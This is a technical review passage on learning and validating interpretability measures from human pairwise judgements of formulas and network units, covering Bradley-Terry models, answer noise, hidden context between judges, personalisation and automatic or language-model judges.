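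The 108 participants had at least two years of management experience. They looked at several versions and rated from 1 to 7 how helpful each was for drawing conclusions about the business. For 53 participants, a program used these ratings to choose a final version, trying unfamiliar settings at first and relying more on the highly rated ones as it learned. The other 55 got a version at random. Everyone then wrote five conclusions based on their final version.

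The 53 participants given personalised versions ended up with 44 different ones, which Rosenberger and colleagues present as evidence that people have distinct needs. However, giving 53 people random versions from a set of 92 would produce about 40 different ones on average, and 44 would not be unusual. The variety alone therefore doesn't show that people have distinct preferences, because a program that had learned very little could also produce it.

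The researchers also report that people's ratings were informative. They converted each rating to positive or negative and measured how far a person's ratings of models with a particular setting departed from an even split. But someone who rated every model as helpful would get the highest result for every setting without preferring any model to another. Small samples also inflate the result, since two random positive or negative ratings would agree half the time, which gives the highest result.

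Personalisation made no significant difference to how useful or easy people found their model, or to the quality of their conclusions. The conclusions averaged 1.82 points out of 6 with personalised models and 1.88 with random ones. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the versions may have been too similar for the choice to matter, or the task too simple. Most participants just described the curves, which they could have done with almost any version.

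### Getting more from fewer answers

Both ML-PIE papers mention that the estimator could start from one trained on other users, but neither trial tested this. Such an estimator would already reflect the preferences that many people share, so it would only need to learn from a new user's answers how that user differs. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) addresses a similar problem with chatbots, where each person makes a few comparisons in one short session and doesn't return. Its method doesn't assume that people fall into a fixed number of types, an assumption that would also be risky for judgements of formulas.

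A better interface could also help, because many students in both trials gave fewer answers than the estimator needed. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports that an interactive dashboard for giving feedback improved a popular way of training AI models on human preferences by 60 per cent. Comparing formulas may not benefit as much.

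Another option is to have a language model rate formulas instead of the user. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), three language models rated formulas for readability, defined as whether someone who knows the subject could restate the formula in one sentence. Language models can rate as many formulas as a search produces, but their ratings aren't specific to a user unless they have information about that user.

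If users could read an estimator, they could also check what it has learned about them. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews systems that learn how people weigh competing goals, such as cost and quality. Some use a decision tree to predict which of two solutions a person will prefer. Others use neural networks or large collections of trees, which are more flexible but harder to read. ML-PIE's estimator is a neural network with three hidden layers, so users who disagree with its scores can't see how it produced them and can only keep answering questions.

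## What inconsistent answers do to a learned measure

ML-PIE and most other systems that learn from comparisons turn people's answers into a single score for each model. The effect of inconsistent answers on those scores depends on the cause of the inconsistency. Random changes in people's answers slow the learning, lasting differences between people make the scores a compromise between their views, and a change of setting can make the scores wrong no matter how many answers there are.

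### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual assumption about how scores produce answers is the Bradley-Terry model. If two formulas A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

How often people choose one formula over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the long sum scores 1.0 and the nested logarithm 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and people choose the long sum 69 per cent of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss.

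The model therefore predicts that people will contradict themselves, mostly on close pairs, but it can't fit every pattern of answers. If people choose the long sum over the nested logarithm 69 per cent of the time, and the nested logarithm over a third formula equally often, the gaps add up to 1.6. The model then predicts that they will choose the long sum over the third formula 83 per cent of the time, but their actual answers may differ.

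Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that a learner then finds the scores that come closest to the real choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the answers broke the model's assumption and 2.8 points when they fit it. Collecting more answers would not remove all of the larger error.

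### Random flips

Suppose that a share p of answers would favour formula A if nobody made mistakes, and that each answer flips with probability e. The share that the learner sees is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Flips at a rate e multiply every share's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, so no share crosses one half while e is below 50 per cent. If the learner sees every pair equally often, the expected order of the formulas stays the same. With ML-PIE's loss, flips multiply the expected loss of every set of scores by 1 − 2e, which doesn't change which set is best. A Bradley-Terry learner also keeps the order, but its scores move closer together. At a flip rate of 14 per cent, a score gap of 4 shrinks to 1.7 and a gap of 0.8 to 0.56.

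Inconsistent answers increase the number of answers a learner needs. When every margin is multiplied by 1 − 2e, it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers to distinguish the margins from chance. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a matching result for a method that trains language models directly on comparisons. Their upper bound on the error grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and falls with the square root of the number of answers.

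| Flip rate | What 50 answers are worth | Answers needed to match 50 perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 37 | 68 |
| 14% | 26 | 96 |
| 20% | 18 | 139 |
| 32% | 6 | 386 |

The circular triads in the packing study gave an estimated flip rate of 14 per cent, with a range of 7 to 32. In the 2024 trial by Nadizar and colleagues, students gave about 50 answers in ten minutes, which would be barely enough even without any flips. At that pace, a student would need about 19 minutes to match 50 perfect answers if the flip rate were 14 per cent, and 77 minutes if it were 32 per cent.

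Chowdhury and colleagues also corrected the loss for a known flip rate:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss of the answer − e × loss of the opposite answer] / (1 − 2e)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that answers without flips would have given. In experiments with film reviews and chatbot answers, the corrected method coped better with added noise than the uncorrected one. However, the correction can't restore the information lost to flips, and it requires knowing or guessing the flip rate. It would also do little for a search program that uses only the order of the scores.

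### Errors on close pairs

Real flips are probably more common on close pairs of formulas. When people judged chatbot answers again after three days, they repeated slight preferences less often than strong ones. A flip on a close pair does little harm by itself, because a reader loses little if the search prefers the slightly harder of two formulas. But learning from close pairs takes many more answers. About 47 answers are usually enough to detect a 70 per cent preference for one formula, but a 55 per cent preference takes about 780.

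This is a problem for systems that collect human judgements on the items they score with the least certainty. The 2021 version of ML-PIE selects the two formulas with the most uncertain scores. Because the tanh function flattens near its limits, these will tend to come from the middle of the range, where scores are close together, although the two need not be a close pair.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated how labelling errors affect programs that learn to classify tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. The programs received labels either for the cases they classified with the least confidence or for cases chosen at random. When the labels were correct, choosing low-confidence cases improved accuracy over random choice by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the course of learning. Uy then added errors, either spread evenly or concentrated on hard cases. On the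 tumour data, concentrated errors reduced the advantage by about one point more than evenly spread ones at six of the eight error rates. On the other two datasets, concentrating the errors made no clear difference, and the average advantage never disappeared, even when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Uy also raised the rate of evenly spread errors until the programs had collected as many wrong answers as they did with concentrated errors. With the counts equal, concentrated errors were no more harmful than evenly spread ones. The main risk of concentrated errors therefore seems to be that the program collects more wrong answers, not that they fall on especially important cases. Asking again about hard cases could reduce that risk.

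Uy's programs started with 20 correct answers, whereas a new user of ML-PIE starts with none. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used real comparisons of chatbot answers and found that asking about uncertain pairs did worse than other methods at first but caught up later. The experiment collected answers in batches of 50, so one student's answers in the 2024 trial of ML-PIE would have filled only the first batch. The simulations of ML-PIE showed a similar delay.

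Showing people only obvious pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Pukdee and colleagues found that samples made up mostly of very easy or very hard comparisons left the options poorly connected to one another, and that poor connections were associated with low accuracy. Comparing only very short formulas with very long ones, for example, gives a learner little information about how to order the short ones.

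### Three coherent readers and a circular majority

Lasting differences between people are a separate problem, because they remain when nobody makes a mistake. Take three formulas:

| Formula | Size | Operations | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: y = sin(ln √x₁) × ln √x₂ | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| B: y = x₁ + x₂x₃ − x₄ + 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| C: y = 3x₁² − 2x₁ + 5 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

Three readers rank formulas A, B and C. One prefers the smallest formula and ranks them A, B, C. Another prefers the fewest operations and ranks them B, C, A. The third prefers the fewest inputs and ranks them C, A, B. Each reader's order is coherent, but the majority preference is circular because two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

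Each formula wins half of its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry learner gives all three the same score, although it could predict every answer if its input included who gave it. Any ranking of the formulas matches at most five of the nine answers. Choosing the majority's favourite in each pair would match six, but no set of scores can do that. The agreement ceiling can therefore be higher than any measure that gives each model a score can reach.

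It is unclear how common such cycles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of judges grows. The result must depend on having many options, because with three options and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9 per cent.

People's preferences aren't random, however. In *TASTE* (2026), designers judged AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced majority cycles in 21 per cent of cases. The actual rate was significantly lower for four criteria and no higher for the other five. *TASTE* concludes that the designers shared a weak common order and did not split into factions. The low rate of cycles rules out factions like the three readers above, but not two camps with opposite tastes. If 60 per cent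 of people rank A, B, C and 40 per cent rank C, B, A, the majority preference is never circular, but a measure that suits the larger camp is wrong about every pair for the smaller one.

All 73 participants in the packing study judged the same three linked pairs, so the published data should show whether the majority's preferences were circular. The same check would work for comparisons of formulas if enough people judged the same linked pairs.

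### What a pooled learner returns

A learner that pools everyone's answers usually doesn't know who gave them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the answers but isn't given to the learner, such as who is answering or what question they had in mind. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry learner ranks the options by Borda count, which is how often an option wins on average against the others. The proof assumes unlimited answers, evenly sampled pairs and a learner that can give each option any score.

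The Borda count can contradict the majority. Suppose that three of five readers prefer the smallest formula and the other two prefer the fewest operations:

| Formula | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The learner puts B first, although most readers prefer A to B. Without C in the data, the learner would have put A first. The learned order of two formulas can therefore depend on which other formulas the search produced, even if no reader's preferences change.

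B is still a defensible choice, because no reader ranks it last and two in five rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring options with broad support and smoothing over sharp disagreement. A bank that needs one formula for all its staff may want that. A team that would rather follow the majority could change the weights in the loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that this can make certain learners follow the majority. Here it would put A first, but it couldn't settle a circular majority.

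No method can learn from simple choices how much each reader cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when choices depend on context the method can't see, even unlimited comparisons can't always identify the option with the highest average value. If three readers slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B because they can't read the logarithms in A, their choices look the same as if all five cared equally. The learned order does match the order of average values when the hidden context has the same random effect on every option, as ordinary carelessness might.

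Pooling can also hide differences between people. If half of the readers rank three formulas A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone guessed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise answers alone can't identify hidden types of judge, and that researchers need rankings of at least three options. If the same person compares each pair among three formulas, the answers supply such a ranking as long as they are consistent and the data record who gave them.

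### How many answers a personal measure needs

Separate measures would suit the three readers perfectly, but only after each reader had answered enough questions. The packing study by Pegler and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many, because it estimated how much people's weights for each property varied. The weight on unusual bin contents had a variance between people of 0.36², or 0.13. An estimate of one person's weight from n two-option answers has an error variance of about 4/n, if the properties vary independently and the choices are fairly even.

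Using the average weight for everyone gives an error variance of 0.13. Estimating each person's weight separately gives an error variance of 4/n, where n is the number of answers from that person, so it is more accurate only with about 31 answers or more. For visual disorder, on which people differed less, it takes 64 answers. These figures assume only a few properties, but the 2024 version of ML-PIE had many more.

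A compromise works better than either extreme:

personal weight = average weight + k × (own estimate − average weight)

Here k is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and 4/n, where n is the number of answers. For bin contents, k is 14 per cent after 5 answers, 45 per cent after 25 and 76 per cent after 100. A new user starts with the shared measure and gradually moves away from it as they give more answers. ML-PIE's warm-up also provides a shared starting point, but its estimator has no rule for how far a given number of answers should move it from that point.

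Results from chatbot studies differ on how much such adjustments help. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user's preferences as a mixture of patterns that all users share. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, this method improved a measure of predictive accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent over a single shared model. Training a separate model for each user worked poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match that result.

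Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (November 2026) found no such benefit in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They fitted a shared measure plus a personal adjustment to two collections of people's preferences between chatbot answers, including PRISM, which the 2025 study had also used. On the other collection, which had 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part predicted 67 per cent of new answers, compared with 64 per cent for the model they started from. Removing the personal adjustments made no difference. For new users who had given only five answers, the adjustments lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

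The method can find personal differences when they are strong. In an artificial population with built-in differences, a user's own measure predicted 91 per cent of answers, while a shared measure predicted 52 per cent. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the model's description of the answers doesn't capture.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. It fitted 99.5 per cent of the answers it had learned from but correctly predicted only 61 per cent of new ones, worse than the model without personalisation. LoRe's published results were higher, apparently because of a bug in the data preparation.

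These results are a reason for caution about the packing study, where allowing for differences between participants more than doubled the explained variation. Pegler and colleagues measured that gain on the same answers they had used to fit the model. The differences may be real, but about 23 answers per person may be too few to estimate them well enough to improve predictions. Fitting the model without a few of each person's answers, then predicting those answers, would test this.

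### A measure that is right in one setting

A learned measure can also fail when people's answers are consistent but concern a different quality from the one it should predict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one measure on people's judgements of which chatbot answers were more helpful, and another on judgements of which were more harmless. The helpfulness measure correctly predicted 72.6 per cent of new helpfulness judgements. The harmlessness measure predicted 49.5 per cent of them, no better than chance. A measure trained on which rules people find plausible could similarly fail to predict which rules they can apply.

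Collecting more answers from the same setting reduces random error, but not the error that comes from applying the measure to a different setting. Suppose that 70 per cent of a class prefer the long sum when they have to calculate outputs, but only 30 per cent do when they have to say what happens if x₂ doubles. Fifty answers about calculating would put the share for that task between about 57 and 83 per cent, and 5,000 would put it between about 69 and 71 per cent. If someone then uses the measure for the question about doubling, the extra answers have only narrowed the range around 70 per cent, when the correct share is 30 per cent.

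Changing the material can have a similar effect, even if the question stays the same. Pukdee and colleagues trained measures on 10,000 comparisons from each of four collections of written replies and tested them all on one of the four. Accuracy was 82 per cent for the measure trained on that collection and between 74 and 78 per cent for the others. Another AI model supplied the test preferences, so the drop may differ with human judges.

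The researchers attribute part of the drop to how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Answers from the experiment by Yu and colleagues, for example, would cover length poorly because the paired formulas differed by at most two symbols. A measure that rewards brevity and one that ignores it would fit those answers almost equally well, but could rank a formula with 5 parts and one with 50 very differently. Adding a few dozen answers about pairs of different lengths would help far more than a tenfold increase in answers about pairs matched for length.

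Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a measure trained on people's judgements of formulas in one setting predicts their judgements in another. Both ML-PIE trials used two datasets, so their data could be used for such a test, at least for students who completed both runs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a way to detect hidden context without knowing what it is. Their learner estimates a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score, and calculates how much of the variation the options themselves explain. In one version, this share was 89 per cent for judgements of helpfulness, 77 per cent for harmlessness and 53 per cent for the two mixed together. From a low share, researchers could tell that people were answering different questions or had different tastes, but not which of the two was happening. A search program could also use the bottom of each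 range as its score, to avoid formulas that some readers find very hard.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tried few of the possible remedies on interpretability judgements:

| Remedy | Interpretability judgements | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating pairs | Packing solutions, with the items or bins reordered | Chatbot answers, robot actions |
| Offering a tie | Comparisons of trees; the final test in the 2024 ML-PIE trial, but not its training | Chatbot answers |
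| Weighting judges by reliability | None found | Robot actions |
| Correcting for a known flip rate | None found | Film reviews, chatbot answers |
| Shared measure with personal adjustments | Packing solutions | Chatbot answers |
| Recording the task or question | Classification trees, but not to train a measure | Chatbot answers |

Repeating pairs is useful for measuring the flip rate but inefficient for training. If people answer each question three times and the majority decides, a flip rate of 14 per cent falls to about 5 per cent. That majority answer is worth about 0.8 of a perfect answer, while three answers about different pairs are together worth about 1.6. Repeating five pairs for each of the 42 students in the 2024 trial would have given 210 repeats for a tenth of their effort. That would be enough to estimate an average flip rate of 14 per cent to within roughly 4 percentage points,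 though five repeats are too few to estimate any one student's rate well.

A tie option removes some of the noise from people who have no preference. Forcing them to choose adds random answers to the data, while counting a tie as half a win for each formula gives the same average without the randomness. However, bored users may choose "equally easy" to avoid reading the formulas. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 usable judgements were ties. The paper used only the 291 strong preferences to train and test its model. This made the data cleaner but discarded nearly two thirds of the judgements, and the resulting accuracy of 72.8 per cent does not measure how well the model handles close pairs.

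**Weighting by reliability** gives more influence to people who give the same answers when asked again. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) had every participant judge the same 20 scenes twice, choosing which actions a robot should take, and weighted each participant's answers by the share of decisions they repeated. But someone who tossed a coin for every action would repeat half of their decisions and so get half the weight of a perfectly consistent participant. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance would fix this.

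Ghafouri and colleagues propose a broader score that also measures whether answers stay the same when the wording or order changes, and suggest reviewing or removing items that people answer inconsistently. Both ideas could distort a measure learned from judgements of formulas. Someone who always picks the shorter formula will be very consistent, while someone who weighs several properties will waver more on close pairs. Removing the pairs that people judge inconsistently would also remove many of the cases in which a learned measure could do better than formula size.

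*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) assumes that the chance of an error depends on both the judge's accuracy and the item's ambiguity, so the system can choose both what to ask and whom to ask. This suits tasks with correct answers. With formulas, researchers would have to estimate each person's accuracy from their consistency, and they couldn't pass one user's questions to a more reliable person if they wanted to learn that user's own preferences.

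Recording the task takes almost no effort when researchers choose it themselves. They can ask which formula is easier "for working out the output by hand" or "for explaining a decision to a customer", and give the learner the task as an input. Collecting enough answers for every task is harder. Fifty answers spread over three tasks leave about 17 for each, so the learner would need a shared measure with an adjustment for each task, as it does for each person. Neither ML-PIE trial named a task, so each student could imagine a different one, and no later analysis can recover which.

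## Checking automatic interpretability scores against human judges

Researchers can also build an interpretability measure by other means and use people's answers to validate it rather than train it. Yu and colleagues did this with the Effective Information Criterion, which they derived from rounding errors before asking people about formulas.

Inconsistent answers do less harm when validating a score than when training one, because they only lower the agreement that even a perfect score could reach and don't change the score itself. But validation doesn't help if the judges take "interpretable" to mean "short", because a count of symbols will then pass the test.

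### What a valid test needs

The test items have to be ones that weren't used to develop the score. If researchers try ten versions of a score on the same human answers and keep the best, that version will probably do worse on other items, because it was selected to fit those answers. The items should also resemble the ones people will use the score on, because distinguishing a formula of 5 parts from one of 50 is much easier than distinguishing two formulas of 15 parts each.

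Each item also needs enough judges. With only a few, the average human rating depends heavily on who happened to answer, so a good automatic score will look poor.

Researchers then need to know how well one person's ratings predict another's. Suppose a score correlates at 0.5 with individual people's ratings. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8, a perfect prediction of the average opinion would reach 0.89, the square root of 0.8, so 0.5 is disappointing. If two people's ratings correlate at only 0.3, the maximum is 0.55, and the score is close to it.

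### Units inside a vision network

The most thorough tests of this kind concern parts of neural networks. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit calculates a number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. In a network that classifies photographs, one unit might have a high activation whenever the photograph contains striped fur. A feature is a pattern that the network has learned to detect, and it may correspond to one unit or be spread over several.

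Someone who reads a formula, such as the long sum from the running example, sees the whole calculation. A unit's calculation is usually far too large to read, so researchers show people images that activate the unit strongly, and people infer what the images have in common. They may then know what a unit responds to without knowing how the network uses it. Understanding every unit separately would still not explain how the units combine to produce a prediction.

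*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people understood 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two further images activated it more. A unit's human score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The study collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 online workers, with about 30 people for each unit.

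These scores measure performance rather than opinion, but the test was easy because the two images came from opposite extremes. People answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly when the examples were photographs. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images.

### The machine interpretability score

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program do the same task. Its machine interpretability score takes four steps:

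1. For each of the two test images, calculate its average similarity to the strongly activating examples and to the weakly activating ones.
2. Subtract the second average from the first, which shows how far the image leans towards the strong examples.
3. Subtract the wrong image's lean from the right image's lean, and convert the difference d into a probability of choosing correctly, 1/(1 + e^(−d/0.16)).
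4. Average this probability over 20 pairs of test images.

For example, if the right image has average similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the wrong one 0.35 and 0.45, the leans are 0.2 and −0.1. The difference is 0.3, and the probability is 87 per cent. (The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier, but no score could then exceed 0.66, and the published ones go up to about 0.99.)

The score depends on human judgements, despite the paper's title. The similarities come from DreamSim, a program tuned to match people's judgements of how similar images are. People's answers to the unit task were used only to set the constant 0.16, and those answers covered 5 per cent of the units. Changing this constant mostly stretches or compresses the scores without reordering the units, so the comparison with human scores is close to a test on new items.

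| Comparison with human scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Individual units from the 2023 study | 0.80 |
| Estimated maximum for those units, given the noise in people's answers | 0.82 |
| Averages for whole networks | 0.98 |
| New units with very high or very low machine scores | 0.85 |

For individual units, the score is about as good as the data can show. Zimmermann and colleagues note that detecting any further improvement might require more human answers. The correlation is higher for whole networks because averaging over many units cancels much of the noise, so it is weak evidence of how far to trust a single unit's score.

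The maximum of 0.82 also shows why the number of judges matters. It implies that two people's single answers about the same unit correlate at only about 0.06, since each answer is just right or wrong. From that figure, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives the best correlation that a perfect score could achieve with different numbers of judges:

| People per unit | Highest possible correlation |
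|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

With five people per unit, the same machine score would have reached a correlation of only about 0.5, and the researchers might have abandoned it.

The test on new units is the most convincing part of the study, because the researchers calculated the machine scores before they collected any answers. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. Then 236 people did the matching task. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units from the earlier study in between.

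A search program also picks out extreme scores, so this is a relevant test. However, comparing two groups that are far apart raises the correlation, which would probably be lower for a sample of ordinary units. The units also came from existing networks. A network trained specifically to get high scores might have units that achieve them but confuse people.

A high score doesn't mean that a unit is useful. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. People can also match images by colour, so the score may correctly predict how well they would do, even though the network had learned nothing.

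### The SemanticLens user studies

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) tested several scores for units in vision networks. Their system, SemanticLens, collects the image patches that activate a unit most and uses a large vision model to turn each patch into a list of numbers, so that patches with similar content get similar lists.

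A unit's clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of its patches. Its polysemanticity is how much it responds to unrelated things, such as dogs and car wheels. To measure this, the system sorts the patches into two groups and subtracts the similarity between the groups' averages from 1. A third score measures how similar two units are.

More than 218 online workers took part in the studies, which gave each score its own task:

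| Score | What people did | How the researchers checked attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Found the odd one out among three groups of images, two of which came from the same unit | Share of correct answers |
| Clarity | Chose the clearer of two groups of images and rated how clear a group was | Pairs in which one group mixed images from random units |
| Polysemanticity | Said whether 20 images had one theme, two, three or more, or none | Sets of images from either one or two units with very high clarity scores |

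The computed scores correlated with people's responses at above 0.74. These correlations describe a selected group, because Dreyer and colleagues kept only 59 of 108 sets of results for similarity and 74 of 90 for clarity. Removing careless answers is reasonable, but some of the people removed may have tried hard and found the task difficult.

The attention check for polysemanticity may have removed attentive people who disagreed with the clarity score. It used units that the score had already rated as having a single theme, so anyone who saw two themes in such a unit would have been marked wrong.

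Researchers also used the studies to choose between versions of the scores. For instance, Dreyer and colleagues found that an earlier definition of polysemanticity matched people's answers less well than their own. Choosing versions this way probably inflated the correlations only slightly, because few versions were compared, but a new study of the final versions would avoid this bias.

They then used the scores to compare ways of training networks, and found that a penalty on unit activations improved every score. The people in the studies had judged only units from ResNets, a family of vision networks, and nobody checked whether people also found the units clearer in networks trained with the penalty.

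### Language models as judges of formulas

A language model can answer the same questions as a human judge. Yu and colleagues asked two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, which formula was more interpretable in each of their 172 pairs, and repeated the question five times per pair with each model. The prompts contained a description of the data, some data points, and the accuracy and length of both formulas. The models chose the more stable formula 72 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people.

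These averages don't show that the models and people chose the same formulas. Suppose a person and a language model each judge 100 pairs, and the person chooses the more stable formula in 70 of them and the model in 72. They could agree on as few as 42 pairs, if they never both choose the less stable formula, or as many as 98, if the model chooses the less stable formula only where the person does too. If they chose independently at these rates, they would agree on about 59.

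Two people in the experiment agreed on roughly 69 to 73 per cent of pairs. A language model would have to agree with individual people about that often to be as good a substitute as another person. Yu and colleagues report only the overall rates, but could calculate the agreement on each pair from the answers they already have.

They describe the models' choices as independent support for the human results, but the support is not fully independent because language models learn from text that people wrote, including mathematics textbooks. If people dislike nested sines only because textbooks rarely contain them, a language model may have learned the same preference.

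### Scoring from a description

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) includes language models in its definition of interpretability. Its system, Obj-Disco, examines how a chatbot's answers change during training and produces a short list of objectives to describe what the training rewarded, such as longer answers. Each objective scores every answer from 0 to 1. An objective counts as interpretable if the scores an evaluator gives using its description differ from the objective's own by at most 0.15 on average.

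This resembles simulatability, since the evaluator must reproduce an output by following a description. The evaluator could be a person, but Obj-Disco uses the average of two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4o-mini also supplies the objective's own scores, so it is partly compared with itself. If it gives the same scores both times, the measured difference is half the gap between the two models. The models could then disagree by 0.30 on average and the objective would still pass.

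Chen and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for people by having 15 online workers score chatbot answers, using the same kind of descriptions, scoring guides and examples as the models. Over 400 judgements, the human and model scores had a correlation of 0.50. They conclude that their automatic check partly captures interpretability and has room for improvement. They don't report how closely the workers agreed with each other, so the correlation could be close to the maximum that the workers' consistency allows, or far below it.

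In another of their experiments, 20 workers saw examples of how a chatbot's answers had changed and picked the matching objective from four options. They were right 40 per cent of the time with examples selected by Obj-Disco and 26 per cent with random examples, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The wrong options were meant to be plausible, which made the task harder. Still, an objective can pass the automatic check and be difficult for people to recognise.

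Researchers could apply the same approach to whole models, calling a formula or tree interpretable if a language model can predict its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a similar test for explanations in which people make the predictions. The score is their accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it, as in Hase and Bansal's work. This subtraction would matter even more if a language model made the predictions, because it might predict many outputs correctly without the explanation.

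For formulas, the result would depend heavily on the language model's ability. A strong model can work out the output of a formula with 60 parts, which few people could follow, and a better model might manage 600. Formulas would seem more interpretable with each new generation of language models, although people would understand them no better. Prediction by a language model is a better standard when another program, rather than a person, has to check the model being interpreted.

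### Repeatability and human understanding

There is a strong practical case for automatic judges because human testing is expensive. The 2023 study of units cost at least $12,000 and covered only a small sample from nine networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that paying people to test as many units as they analysed, 70 million from 835 networks, would cost over a billion dollars. They used the machine score instead and found that more accurate networks tend to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of −0.54.

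A search for formulas needs this speed too. One run of ML-PIE needs up to 12,800 scores, far more than the 50 or so answers a student gave in the 2024 trial. A computed score is also repeatable, so a difference between two formulas can't come from a judge's tiredness. A language model's answers are less repeatable when they involve random sampling, which is why Yu and colleagues asked about each pair several times.

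The main objection is that repeatability is not evidence of human understanding. Counting the letters in a formula gives the same result every time, but it is a poor measure of interpretability. Asking a language model the same question repeatedly removes only the random part of its error. If the model overrates formulas that look like textbook physics, it will do so every time, and a search guided by its answers will produce more and more such formulas.

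Defenders of automatic scores can cite validation, rather than repeatability, as their evidence. This evidence is strong for the machine interpretability score, which predicted how people would do on units they had not yet seen. But it covers only the task and kind of material tested, and neither study of language models has comparable evidence.

Another reply, which Dreyer and colleagues suggest, is that computed measures can be more reliable than people. In the odd-one-out task, people found the right group 86 per cent of the time, while the SemanticLens similarity score identified it in over 97 per cent of cases. Dreyer and colleagues add, however, that online workers often rush.

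But a measure of interpretability has to predict which cases people find hard, and a program that finds nearly all of them easy may be bad at this. The similarity score was worse than people's own ratings of confidence and similarity at identifying the cases where people often chose the wrong group.

Researchers can also use the automatic judge only to shortlist formulas, and have people compare those. If people clearly prefer formulas from a search guided by the score to formulas from an ordinary search, a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to show it. The comparisons would include formulas selected for their high scores, where errors in the score are most likely to appear.
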